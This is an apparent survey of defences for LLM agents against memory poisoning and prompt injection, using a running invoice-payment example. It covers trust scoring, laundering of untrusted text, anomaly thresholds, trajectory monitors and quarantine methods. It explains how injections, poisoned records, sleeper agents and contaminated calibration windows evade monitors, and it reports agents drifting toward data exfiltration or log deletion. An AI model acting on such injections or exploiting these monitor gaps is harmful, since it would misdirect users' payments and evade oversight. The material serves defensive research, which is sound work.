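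Sunil and colleagues ran the defence twice with its default settings, each time using one model as both agent and guard. The defence was far too strict with GPT-4o-mini, where all 23 candidate records scored 0.4 or lower. The system rejected every one, including the harmless ones, so the agent had no long-term memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system was far too lax and accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned.

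The results Sunil and colleagues report suggest a problem that careful calibration of the threshold, which they conclude is needed, would not fix. In the Gemini run, all the accepted records scored exactly 1.0 and all the rejected ones 0.40 or less, so any threshold between those values would have made the same decisions. No threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned records from the 28 harmless ones accepted with them, and the filter at retrieval would have removed none of the 82 either. The scoring failed to separate them even though one check compared the agent's answers with the correct answers in the dataset, which a working hospital system would not have.

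In a separate experiment without the defence, ordinary records in the memory did more to stop the attack. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 62 percent of the time when the memory was empty, but less than 7 percent of the time when it already held six harmless records, two of them about the targeted patient. The success rate rose to 38 percent when the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three and the attacker planted four records instead of two.

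### Earning trust in order to abuse it

A tool can also behave well while the agent tests it and do harm only when the agent relies on it. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,970 such cases and matched safe ones. The agent makes three trial calls to an unfamiliar tool and then proposes a final call. The malicious version does harm only if the final call meets a hidden condition, such as an export with cross-checking switched off. The safe version has the same interface and nearly the same final call.

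Two published safeguards and a simple LLM judge accepted every harmful call. GPT-5.4, judging with the full record, accepted 22 percent of the harmful calls and rejected 80 percent of the safe ones. Rejecting that many safe calls would make the agent nearly useless. Yan and colleagues' detector, VISTA-Guard, counts warnings and inconsistencies in the trial calls, adds features of the proposed call, and passes both to a fine-tuned model. Its best version accepted 4.2 percent of the harmful calls and rejected 5.0 percent of the safe ones. On unfamiliar families of tools, it accepted 2.4 percent of the harmful calls but rejected 25.5 percent of the safe ones.

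Training explains part of the lead over the judges, which were given no examples from the benchmark. A basic logistic regression trained on the same input as VISTA-Guard accepted 9.1 percent of harmful calls and rejected 17.7 percent of safe ones. The detector's input also matters. With a different underlying model, a version given only the final call rejected 89 percent of safe calls, one given only the trial calls rejected 41 percent, and one given both rejected 19 percent.

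A clean record is useful evidence about an action only when considered together with that action. Even then, detection depends on the tool making a mistake during the trial. In Yan and colleagues' detailed example, two of the three trial calls had already returned consistency warnings. A tool that behaved perfectly until the final call would leave much less evidence, and the benchmark doesn't include attackers who adapt to the detector.

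### How untrusted text gains standing

An attacker who can't earn trust may be able to borrow it. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering, and identifies three ways in which text from an untrusted source can come to look trustworthy inside an agent's memory. In the invoice example they would work like this:

- **Summarising.** The assistant reads the planted email and writes a note in its own words that the supplier has a new account. The note now looks like the assistant's own knowledge, and the link back to the email may be lost.
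- **Echoing.** A trusted tool, such as the company's document search, returns the attacker's text, which then appears to come from the tool.
- **Repetition.** The attacker plants the same account number in an email, a web page and a shared file, so that three records seem to confirm one another.

None of these requires the attacker to touch the memory directly, and the first is a routine part of how agents keep notes.

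Louck's countermeasure sets a record's authority when the system writes it. Records from the user or an approved tool may support actions, and the agent's own notes may inform its answers. Records from outside may do neither on their own authority, though the agent can still show them to the user with their source. Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest trust level among them. A note that summarises an outside email therefore still counts as outside content, however harmless it sounds, and so does the output of a trusted tool that received outside text.

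Before a payment or other consequential action, a gate checks whether the key value, such as the account number, came from an untrusted record. If it did, the action needs confirmation from two independent trusted sources or a fresh approval from the user for that exact action. Three copies of the attacker's claim would not meet this requirement, because none comes from a trusted source.

### What the origin-bound gate proves and assumes

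Louck compared five set-ups on eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures are percentages pooled over the models:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Laundered attacks that succeed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions that run without asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Trust score from content | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Tracking what each record derives from | 0 | 47 | 0 |
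| Control within a single session | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Origin-bound authority | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Content trust scoring stopped every direct attack, but laundered attacks still succeeded 68 percent of the time, the same rate as with no defence. However, the scoring rule was a simple stand-in that Louck wrote. It approves an action if any supporting record looks harmless or if at least two records agree, so an attacker can get an action approved by repeating a claim. Louck names SuperLocalMemory as an example of this class but didn't test it. That system bases its score on the behaviour of the agent that writes the record.

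A smaller test on three models was fairer to content scoring. An LLM judge rated how malicious each record was, and Louck varied the threshold. At the best setting that let every legitimate action through, 25.9 percent of laundered attacks succeeded. Reducing that to 3.7 percent meant blocking two-thirds of the legitimate actions. The judge was much better than the stand-in, but no threshold gave both security and usefulness.

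The theory behind these results is a separation theorem. It ranks authority as untrusted, agent, then trusted, and calls a defence malleable if some sequence of laundering steps can raise a record's rank without real consent from a trusted source or the user. A system is secure if no untrusted record ever causes a consequential action without two independent trusted confirmations or a fresh user approval. The theorem has three parts:

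1. Any gate that decides from a record's content, or from a derivation link that rewriting can erase, is malleable, and some sequence of steps breaks security.
2. Without recording origin at the time of writing, security also fails.
3. A gate that binds authority to origin, and raises it only through independent trusted confirmations or user approval, is secure.

A model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a small formal system, verified all three parts for a memory with three slots and at most two sessions. For the third part, it covered 3,270 reachable states. Louck also argues that the result extends to memories of any size, though part of that argument is by hand. The first part shows that a laundering sequence can succeed in the model, but not how likely a real agent's summary is to fool a real detector. The judge's results suggest that this likelihood can be well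 below 100 percent.

The origin-bound gate's 0 percent result assumes that the system labels every channel correctly, the trusted sources are independent, and the attacker doesn't control the user's approvals. The gate also has to know which record supplied the value in a proposed action, which is harder when the model has combined fragments from several records. The labels in the main test were correct by design, so the result mostly confirms that the software follows its rule and provides little evidence of how often a real deployment would mislabel a source. For example, a developer who treats all local files as trusted would mislabel a README that a stranger wrote.

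Louck tested what happens when trusted sources are compromised. With one compromised source, no attacks succeeded. With two independently compromised sources, 67 percent did, and requiring three confirmations brought the rate back to zero. When the two sources shared an upstream provider, a gate that only counted confirmations also let 67 percent of attacks through, while one that accounted for the shared provider let none through.

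Louck's gate covers only consequential actions. An assistant could still give the user a false account number from memory, and the user might then pay that account manually. The user must also approve every legitimate payment that two independent trusted sources haven't confirmed, so the burden on the user depends on how often such sources are available, which Louck leaves for future work.

### Trust-Gated Capability Control

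Nipu and colleagues propose a way to combine several trust scores into permissions that an agent can lose at any moment. They start from a conflict described in earlier research, in which agents complete more tasks when they trust one another more, but also expose more to a compromised partner. If permissions depend only on how cooperative an agent seems, a sleeper agent keeps its access by staying agreeable.

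Their proposal tracks five layers of trust for each agent: whether its claims are reliable, whether it behaves well, whether it keeps to its role, how it fares socially, and whether it follows institutional rules. Each layer has its own Beta score *T*, with the forgetting factor described above. A weak lower layer reduces every layer that depends on it:

effective trust of layer *j* = *T*_j × the product, over each lower layer *k*, of [1 − *C*_jk(1 − *T*_k)]

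*C*_jk measures how strongly layer *j* depends on layer *k*, from 0 to 1. If an agent scores 0.95 for behaviour but only 0.2 for reliability, and behaviour depends on reliability with a strength of 0.8, its effective behavioural trust is 0.95 × (1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.2)), or about 0.34.

The controller then combines the five effective scores in a weighted average that leans towards the lowest. An agent receives a capability only if this average reaches the capability's threshold and each layer that the capability specifically requires reaches that layer's threshold. The controller repeats the calculation at every step and withdraws the capability as soon as either condition fails.

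Nipu and colleagues prove that high behavioural trust can't compensate for a collapse in a layer that all the others depend on. If that layer's score falls to δ or below, the agent loses every capability whose threshold is above κδ. Here κ = *w*^(1/*p*), where *w* is the smallest of the five weights and *p* is a negative number that controls how strongly the average leans towards the lowest score.

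The strength of the guarantee depends on these settings. With five equal weights, *p* = −5 and δ = 0.2, κ is 1.38, so the agent loses every capability with a threshold above a limit of about 0.28. With *p* = −1, κ is 5 and the limit is 1.0, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any capability is revoked, although the actual average may still be low enough to revoke some. The proposal also shifts weight over time towards the layers that cause the most failures. If that reduces the smallest weight to 0.01, the limit at *p* = −5 rises from 0.28 to 0.50.

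The proof also assumes that the measured score falls when an agent is compromised. Nipu and colleagues state this as the assumption that each layer has a noisy but informative check. An attacker who can fool the reliability check keeps δ high, and the theorem then offers little protection. Sunil and colleagues ran into this problem when their guard model gave 54 poisoned records a perfect score.

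The supporting evidence is a numerical simulation. The bounds on combined trust held in 20,000 random draws, the scores settled within 0.007 of the predicted values, and a sleeper agent lost its permissions within a few interactions after its reliability score collapsed. These results check the mathematics, but they don't show whether a workable reliability check exists for LLM agents or how quickly it would detect a real compromise.

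## Flagging outliers by percentile

Nipu and colleagues assume that each layer of trust is backed by an informative check, and anomaly detection is one candidate. A classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 learns from examples of attacks. An anomaly filter learns only what normal content looks like and flags whatever departs from it, so in principle it could catch new kinds of attack.

The usual procedure has four steps:

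1. The developer collects observations that are presumably harmless. These form the calibration set.
2. A scoring program gives each one an anomaly score.
3. The developer sorts the scores and picks a percentile as the threshold. With 2,000 observations and the 95th percentile, the threshold is the 1,900th lowest score.
4. The gate flags any new observation that scores above the threshold.

### Three anomaly scores

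One common score measures how improbable the text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a text of *T* tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*T*) × the sum of ln *p*(token given earlier tokens)]

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Because perplexity is an average over all tokens, a short anomaly can have little effect on the score of a long text. A 100-token email in which every token has a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. If ten of those tokens are replaced with gibberish tokens with a probability of 0.001 each, the perplexity rises only to about 7.

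Perplexity filters for LLMs date from 2023, when a prominent kind of jailbreak ended in a machine-optimised string of near-gibberish. These filters can flag such strings because they are very improbable, but an outsider who wants an invoice paid to another account can write a polite email whose wording is not unusual. Even against optimised text, Tian and colleagues' perplexity filter stopped every attack only by blocking most harmless content too.

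Another anomaly score uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The score can be a new text's average distance from, say, its ten nearest neighbours in the calibration set. For the invoice assistant, a forged payment request would lie close to genuine ones because they share a subject, while a harmless notice about a fire drill might lie much further away.

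The third kind of score applies to the agent's actions. Suppose that in 1,000 normal runs, the assistant follows a supplier lookup with a payment 400 times and with a change to the supplier's bank details twice. The surprise of each step is −ln *p*, where *p* is the fraction of runs in which it occurs, so the payment scores 0.9 and the change of details 6.2. *Whetstones* (2026) applies the same idea to malware on ordinary computers, not to LLM agents. One event scored 10.52 with python3 listed as its parent process, but 0.07 with bash.

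That system originally scored each event by its most surprising token, so one rare but harmless token could mask anomalies elsewhere. It now sets a separate threshold for each of eight fields, at the 99.5th percentile of harmless scores. Each threshold flags only 0.5 percent of harmless events, but because an event can exceed any of the eight, up to 4 percent of harmless events may raise an alarm.

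### What the percentile fixes

A 95th-percentile threshold flags about 5 percent of harmless observations by construction, provided new ones resemble the calibration set. Even a gate that scored observations at random would flag 5 percent of harmless ones, but it would also flag only 5 percent of attacks and miss the other 95 percent.

The miss rate depends on how many attacks score above the threshold, which can't be estimated from the calibration set. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows how widely the miss rate can vary. It compared fifteen injection detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 1 percent of the harmless texts in each test. These detectors are trained classifiers, but the threshold works the same way. The table gives the share of attacks that five of the detectors caught. τ-bench simulates customer-service agents, and BIPIA plants instructions in emails,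 tables and answers to coding questions.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Every entry has the same false-alarm rate, but the miss rate ranges from 0 to 99.5 percent. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains its best result.

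A detector that ranks attacks above harmless content well overall can still miss many attacks at a high percentile threshold. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that several detectors with high AUCs did poorly under strict limits on false alarms. For example, if harmless and malicious scores both follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.90 means that a 95th-percentile threshold catches about 57 percent of attacks and a 99th-percentile threshold only about 30 percent.

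### The conformal version

A percentile calculated from a small sample is only an estimate. Conformal anomaly detection adjusts the calculation so that the limit on false alarms holds exactly for a finite calibration set. Given *n* calibration scores and a new observation with score *s*, it calculates:

*p*-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above *s*) / (*n* + 1)

The gate flags the observation if this value is at most α, the tolerated false-alarm rate. With 99 calibration scores and α = 5 percent, it flags an observation only if at most four calibration scores equal or exceed its score.

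If the new observation is harmless and comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top five is 5 percent, or less if there are ties. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that this guarantee is largely independent of the scoring model. With a bad score, the chance of flagging a harmless observation still stays within 5 percent, but the filter catches few attacks. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes the version that most systems would use, which splits the harmless data in two, builds the score from one part and calibrates it on the other. The system can then store the calibration scores and compute only one new score for each new observation.

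The smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a strict limit needs a large calibration set. To enforce the 0.26 percent cap calculated earlier for 20-observation tasks, a developer needs at least 384 harmless observations. With fewer, the gate could never flag anything.

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. With 99 scores and α = 5 percent, a particular gate's false-alarm rate will usually be between 1.7 and 10 percent. With 999 scores, the range narrows to about 3.7 to 6.4 percent. A developer who needs confidence in the gate actually in use should therefore collect far more scores than the minimum.

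*ConformalGuard* (2026) compared a conformal threshold with one chosen in the ordinary way on validation data, using emails scored by GPT-4o. The target false-alarm rate was 1 percent. On the test emails, the ordinary threshold gave a rate of 1.9 percent and the conformal threshold gave 0.5 percent. The conformal gate caught only 28.5 percent of the malicious emails when it used a single GPT-4o score, but 73.2 percent when it used the average of three, at almost the same false-alarm rate. Averaging raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105.

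### When new content differs from the calibration set

The conformal guarantee holds only if new harmless observations are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that they differ from it only by chance. An agent's traffic often breaks this requirement because users take on new tasks and developers connect new tools.

A calibration set can be almost useless if its text comes from the wrong setting. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2 percent of business emails in Liu's tests, but 30 percent of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and 67 percent of those from τ-bench. Tool outputs are mostly records and short confirmations, which don't look much like ordinary prose. PIGuard gave the maximum score, 1.00, to a message that only confirmed a password update.

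A percentile threshold misses its target rate by less when new data closely resemble the calibration data. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a filter that removes suspicious pages from search results before a model reads them. They set the threshold to remove at most 0.5 percent of harmless results on 154 calibration queries. On 300 new queries about the same collection of scientific abstracts, the filter removed between 0.59 and 0.65 percent of harmless results. The rate exceeded its limit by up to 30 percent even with a random split of similar queries, which is about as favourable as conditions get.

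A limited literature search found no direct test of a percentile filter on agent observations using an anomaly score learned only from harmless data. The closest study, *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), again uses trained detectors. Biswas set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of 399 harmless prompts, so only about four prompts determined each threshold. Biswas then tested the detectors, with thresholds unchanged, on 778 harmless emails and tables and 150 injections in such documents. The injections told the model to do things like answer in code or in another language.

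| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Injections missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 1% | 39.7% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1% | 14.5% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 1% | 2.7% | 96.7% |
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 1% | 0.1% | 80.5% |

The judge and ProtectAI's classifier failed for different reasons. The judge ranked injected documents above harmless ones 91 percent of the time, but it generally gave documents low scores, so the threshold was too high. Recalibrating it on harmless documents would probably have helped a lot. ProtectAI's classifier ranked injected documents higher only 42 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, and moving its threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

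### A contaminated window

Some systems recalculate the threshold from recent traffic, partly to keep up with such changes, but that traffic may include attacks. Suppose the invoice assistant keeps a rolling window of its last 1,000 observations, and the 100 with the highest scores are malicious. A 95th-percentile threshold flags only the top 50, so the other 50 malicious observations pass.

The anomaly score in this example is perfect, since every attack scores higher than every harmless observation. The filter still misses half the attacks because the rule flags 5 percent of the window whatever the window contains:

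| Malicious share of the window | Malicious items that pass | Harmless items flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | – | 5% |
| 1% | 0% | 4% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% |
| 20% | 75% | 0% |

In a clean window, the same rule flags 50 harmless observations. An operator who watches only false alarms would therefore think the filter was improving as the attack grew.

If the rule flags a share *q* of the window and a larger share *c* is malicious, then 1 − *q*/*c* of the malicious items pass. Stricter thresholds are therefore easier to overwhelm. A 99.9th-percentile threshold flags 0.1 percent of the window, so half the attacks get through once they make up 0.2 percent. This is a serious problem for agents because long tasks require very low false-alarm rates. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate per window of text would flag 98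 percent of harmless documents that are 402 windows long. A fixed calibration set doesn't drift this way, but attacks already in it raise the threshold that similar attacks must later exceed to be flagged.

Thresholds based on averages have a related weakness. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a way to repair an agent's poisoned memory. At each round, the system calculates the mean and standard deviation of all the records' scores and flags records more than η standard deviations below the mean. Poisoned records lower the mean and increase the standard deviation. Both effects lower the threshold, so some poisoned records can escape flagging.

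If all harmless records have one score and all poisoned records have a single lower score, the rule flags the poisoned records only if their share of the memory is below 1/(1 + η²). This limit is 20 percent for η = 2 and 10 percent for η = 3. Above the limit, the rule flags none of them, however low they score. The system also keeps a running suspicion score for each record, but this rises only when a record falls below the threshold, so it can't make up for a threshold that is too low.

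### Evidence from a web firewall

The best measurements of a contaminated baseline come from web application security. *WAPP* (2026) describes a system that learns from live traffic what each field of a web form normally contains, then blocks anything else. The study did not test LLM agents.

Without filtering of the training data, a small amount of poison defeated the learned rule. On a username field with 990 harmless training records, the rule blocked all ten test attacks when the data were clean. With 0.2 percent poison, or about two records, it admitted 17 percent of the attacks on average. At 0.5 percent it admitted half, and at 1 percent it admitted all of them. The false-alarm rate stayed at zero throughout, so legitimate users would have noticed nothing.

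That username rule is much more fragile than a percentile threshold. It learns which characters a field may contain, so a few poisoned values can add a dangerous character to the allowed set. Poisoning 0.2 percent of the data would barely move a 95th-percentile threshold.

WAPP's defence first checks the training records, using signals such as earlier firewall alerts, failed requests and sudden bursts of activity. In a separate test, 40 of 116 poisoned records (34 percent) passed this filter. The system also writes no rule for a page with too little traffic from too few sources, and it allows a special character only if at least 90 percent of the observed values contain it. With all these measures in place, 9 percent of test attacks got through, down from 35 percent.

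The 90 percent rule blocks many legitimate inputs. With the defence on, no attacks passed on the username field even at 10 percent poison, but the firewall blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. On a free-text comment field, it blocked every legitimate comment. Emails and web pages are much more like comments than usernames, so an agent's filter would probably have the same problem.

The operator also has to collect the baseline while the agent is running. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from security specialists at the SANS Institute and AWS to gather at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules, starting with the riskiest agents. Those agents run without tuned rules during that period, and any attack in it can become part of the baseline.

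### Ordinary attacks and unusual legitimate content

Even with a clean baseline, the method assumes that attacks are unusual and harmless content is not. In business email, the opposite is often true. A forged notice of new bank details can read just like a genuine one, and its account number is no less predictable. A first invoice from a foreign supplier, or a security bulletin that quotes an attack, is rare but legitimate. Biswas also tested harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. With their thresholds still set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the three classifiers flagged 13 to 46 percent of these prompts, while the LLM judge flagged 3 percent.

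An injected instruction can also look less suspicious when the text around it is normal. Biswas placed the same harmless-sounding instructions inside 600 characters of either a coherent document or meaningless padding. ProtectAI's classifier gave them an average score of 0.600 in the padding and 0.007 in the document. Attackers get this advantage without extra effort, since an indirect injection usually arrives inside a real email or web page.

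The agent's actions may look just as ordinary. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studied runs in which an agent used only legitimate tools but drifted from the user's task towards goals such as copying data out or deleting logs. It tested nine scores on individual steps, including measures of uncertainty and consistency, each with three models. The best of the 27 combinations had an AUC of 73 percent, and predictive entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, stayed close to chance. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a 95th-percentile threshold at that AUC would catch only about 22 percent of the drifting steps.

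The AUC on the same runs rose to between 97 and 99 percent when an LLM compared each run with the user's request and scored how far the agent had departed from its role, its goal and the available evidence. The analysis used completed runs, so it doesn't show that a monitor could have intervened in time, but it does suggest that departures from the task are easier to detect than unusual steps.

### TraceAegis and TrajAD

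TraceAegis looks for anomalies in whole sequences of tool calls. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, use no percentile. Their system learns rules from normal runs and flags any run that breaks one:

1. A gateway records each tool call with its inputs and outputs.
2. An algorithm works out which tools normally come before which others, and splits each run into short units that respect this order.
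3. An LLM summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to an orthopaedics referral.
4. For a new run, the system first checks whether its units have appeared before. If they have, an LLM checks whether the conditions hold.

They tested it on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to clinic departments and one that handles purchase requests. Each had 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal runs contained unfamiliar, malicious sequences caused by improper user requests or manipulated tool outputs. The other half followed a familiar order but made a wrong connection, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

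Liu and colleagues don't state false-alarm rates. Their accuracy figures fit a test set of 300 normal runs per agent, and the last column rests on that assumption:

| Model inside TraceAegis | Agent | Abnormal runs missed | Normal runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Clinic | 3.7% | about 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Purchasing | 6.7% | about 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Clinic | 3.0% | about 8% |
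| GPT-OSS-120B | Purchasing | 6.7% | about 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Clinic | 6.7% | about 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Purchasing | 28.7% | about 22% |

The learned rules helped, as DeepSeek-V3 missed 22 percent of the abnormal clinic runs without them. For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model tested and missed only runs in a familiar order. In a separate exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 planted sequence anomalies, though that test has no published false-alarm rate.

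All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, which suits this method. A general assistant constantly produces legitimate but previously unrecorded sequences, which the check on familiar units would flag. The tasks in AgentDyn, which all require the agent to revise its plan, would be a much harder test.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead learns from examples of faults. The team took successful agent runs in areas such as mathematics, coding and web navigation, and altered a step in each to create a faulty copy. The faults were errors that made the task fail, redundant steps, and continuing when the agent should have stopped; none was a prompt injection. The resulting 63,484 runs were half normal and half faulty, and the team used 90 percent of them to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

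On the remaining runs, TrajAD had a precision (the share of its flags that are correct) of 82.9 percent and a recall (the share of faults it finds) of 82.5 percent. The same model without the training had 79.1 and 69.0 percent. TrajAD identified the faulty step in 54 percent of cases, compared with under 10 percent for the untrained models. Knowing the faulty step would let an agent go back to just before the error instead of starting again. When the training data left out one area, TrajAD detected faults there almost as well, but identified the faulty step only 38 percent of the time.

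These figures don't show how well TrajAD would detect an injection that leads the agent to the wrong account in a few competent steps. Precision would also be lower where faults are rarer than in this even mix.

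## What quarantine does with suspicious content

The agent's software can simply delete an observation that a gate has flagged, but flagged content often includes something the task needs. Suppose the invoice assistant opens an email thread in which the supplier's message gives the amount due, $1,200, and an attacker's message tells the assistant to send the money to a different account. If the gate flags the whole thread, deleting it removes the amount due along with the attacker's instruction.

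The software could then treat the thread in any of four ways. In the table, the acting model is the one that can call tools.

| Treatment | What the acting model sees | Who can release the content | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the thread with a notice | Only the notice | Usually nobody during the task | Hide useful content by planting an injection beside it |
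| Remove the suspected instruction | The rest of the thread | The filter, which passes whatever it leaves in place | Plant a false fact that doesn't look like an instruction |
| Have a model without tools read the thread | A reference, or a restricted value such as an amount | Software following fixed rules, or the user | Get the reader to return a false value |
| Hold the thread in memory until someone confirms it | A reference, until someone approves the value | The user or a verifier model | Get a false value approved |

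### Replacing the observation with a notice

Replacing the quarantined content with a notice keeps the attacker's instruction from the acting model, but it also removes the $1,200 figure. Unless the developer has added a review step, nobody can restore that figure in time for the payment.

In an example from *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026), a user asked an agent to transfer an account's balance to Alice but leave enough for the electricity bill. The account held $1,810.00 and the bill was $156.90, so the correct transfer was $1,653.10. The web page with the billing form also contained an injected instruction, and PIGuard, one of the detectors compared earlier, replaced the entire page with a notice. The agent never found the bill, so it guessed $100 and sent Alice $1,710.00. The attack counted as a failure because the attacker got nothing, but the account no longer held enough to pay the bill.

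An agent that stopped and asked the user would have avoided the mistake. But anyone who can add text to a page can still cause the gate to hide that page from the agent. In the invoice example, a crude injection that the gate is sure to catch could keep the supplier from being paid. This lowers utility under attack without raising the attack success rate. With PIGuard, GPT-4o completed 49 percent of AgentDojo tasks without attacks and 19 percent with them, although only 1.2 percent of the attacks succeeded.

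### Removing only the suspected instruction

PromptArmor tries to cut out the attacker's message and keep the supplier's. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, use an ordinary LLM as a guard, with no special training:

1. The software gives the guard model the new observation and asks whether it contains an injected prompt.
2. If the answer is yes, the guard model copies out the injected text.
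3. The copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the software searches for the same words in the same order, with any characters allowed between them.
4. It deletes the matching passage and gives the rest to the acting model.

Taken literally, the search rule in step 3 can delete too much. Suppose the supplier's message begins "Please find our invoice attached" and the attacker's message, further down, also begins with "Please". A search that starts at the first "Please" and allows any gap between words would match everything from there to the end of the attack, including the $1,200. Limiting the gap would prevent this.

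Shi and colleagues tested four guard models on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the acting model and four standard attack templates. They counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of the templates worked.

| Guard model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
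| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.1% | 76.4% |

GPT-4.1 was a good guard, even though more than half of the attacker's goals succeeded when it acted as the agent without a defence. A model that follows an injection during a task can apparently still detect one when detection is its only task. With the three stronger guards, the agent also completed more tasks under attack than it did without a defence, because it could continue the user's task after the deletion.

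Zhang and Lu report much worse figures for PromptArmor. With GPT-4o as the acting model, utility under attack was 21 percent on AgentDojo and 2 percent on AgentDyn. They break down results by setting for most other defences but not for PromptArmor, and they describe it as enclosing untrusted content in structured blocks, which doesn't match Shi and colleagues' account. They may therefore have used a different set-up. The poor AgentDyn result is still plausible, since a guard could mistake that benchmark's helpful third-party instructions for attacks.

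Even a perfect version of this filter would leave false facts in place. If the attacker adds a line with a new account number to the invoice's footer, that line contains no instruction for the filter to remove.

### Cleaning the context and carrying on

AgentSentry also removes passages, but it first tests whether the agent's next action depends on them. The method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, works like this:

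1. After a tool returns content and before the agent acts, the software saves the agent's state.
2. It runs the agent's next step twice from that state without executing any tools. One run keeps the user's request. The other replaces the request with a fixed question, which asks whether the returned content is trying to control the agent and requests exact quotations.
3. It deletes the quoted passages and repeats both runs.
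4. It compares the proposed actions. Two actions match only if they use the same tool with the same values.
5. If it detects a takeover, it keeps the cleaned content and has the agent continue from there.

The main comparison uses the two runs that keep the user's request:

dependence = share of runs proposing the action before cleaning − share proposing it after cleaning

In the invoice example, the assistant first proposes a payment to the attacker's account. After the software deletes the attacker's message, the assistant proposes a payment to the supplier instead. The original action appears in all the runs before cleaning and none after it, so its dependence score is 1. The system raises an alarm if this score is above 0 and the action that the content suggested in the question runs also disappears after cleaning. The system also checks for trends over three successive tool results and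 for suspicious actions that the agent carries out later.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on 949 AgentDojo attack cases with each of three models, and no attack succeeded. The 95 percent confidence interval for each model's attack success rate extends to 0.39 percent. Average utility under attack was 74 percent for GPT-4o (50 percent without a defence), 72 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo (40 percent) and 82 percent for Qwen3-Max (58 percent). AgentSentry intervened in 2 to 5 percent of harmless tasks.

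One of their experiments isolates the benefit of continuing a task after an alarm. On 560 workspace cases, they compared the full system with a version that used the same detection method but ended the task at an alarm. No attack succeeded against either version. The full system completed 92 percent of the user's tasks, and the other version completed 55 percent.

The extra runs raised the average time on harmless tasks with Qwen3-Max from 17 to 38 seconds. The method was weaker against attacks that unfolded over many steps or passed through memory, and 11 of 96 such attacks succeeded.

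Before a cleaned task continues, AgentSentry checks that each sensitive value in the new action comes from the user's request, the trusted state of the software or the content left after cleaning. A false account number in the invoice's footer would pass this check, because cleaning leaves the footer in place. In tests designed to defeat the method, both attacks that survived supplied a plausible but false recipient without giving any instruction.

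### Letting a model without tools read the content

Isolation keeps the acting model from reading the thread. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison described in 2023. In that pattern, one model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. The software between them gives the planner references to values it can't see.

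For the invoice, the steps would be:

1. The acting model receives the user's request and asks the reader for the amount due.
2. The reader goes through the thread and returns 1,200. The software stores this value and gives the acting model a reference to it.
3. The acting model calls the payment tool with this reference and the account number from the company's database.
4. The software puts in the real amount just before the tool runs.

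The reader can't make payments, even if the attacker's message fools it, but it can still return $12,000 instead of $1,200. If the plan also takes the account number from the thread, the reader can return the attacker's account, and the assistant would then send the money there while following its plan exactly. Requiring the reader to return a number prevents it from passing on a sentence but doesn't ensure that the number is correct.

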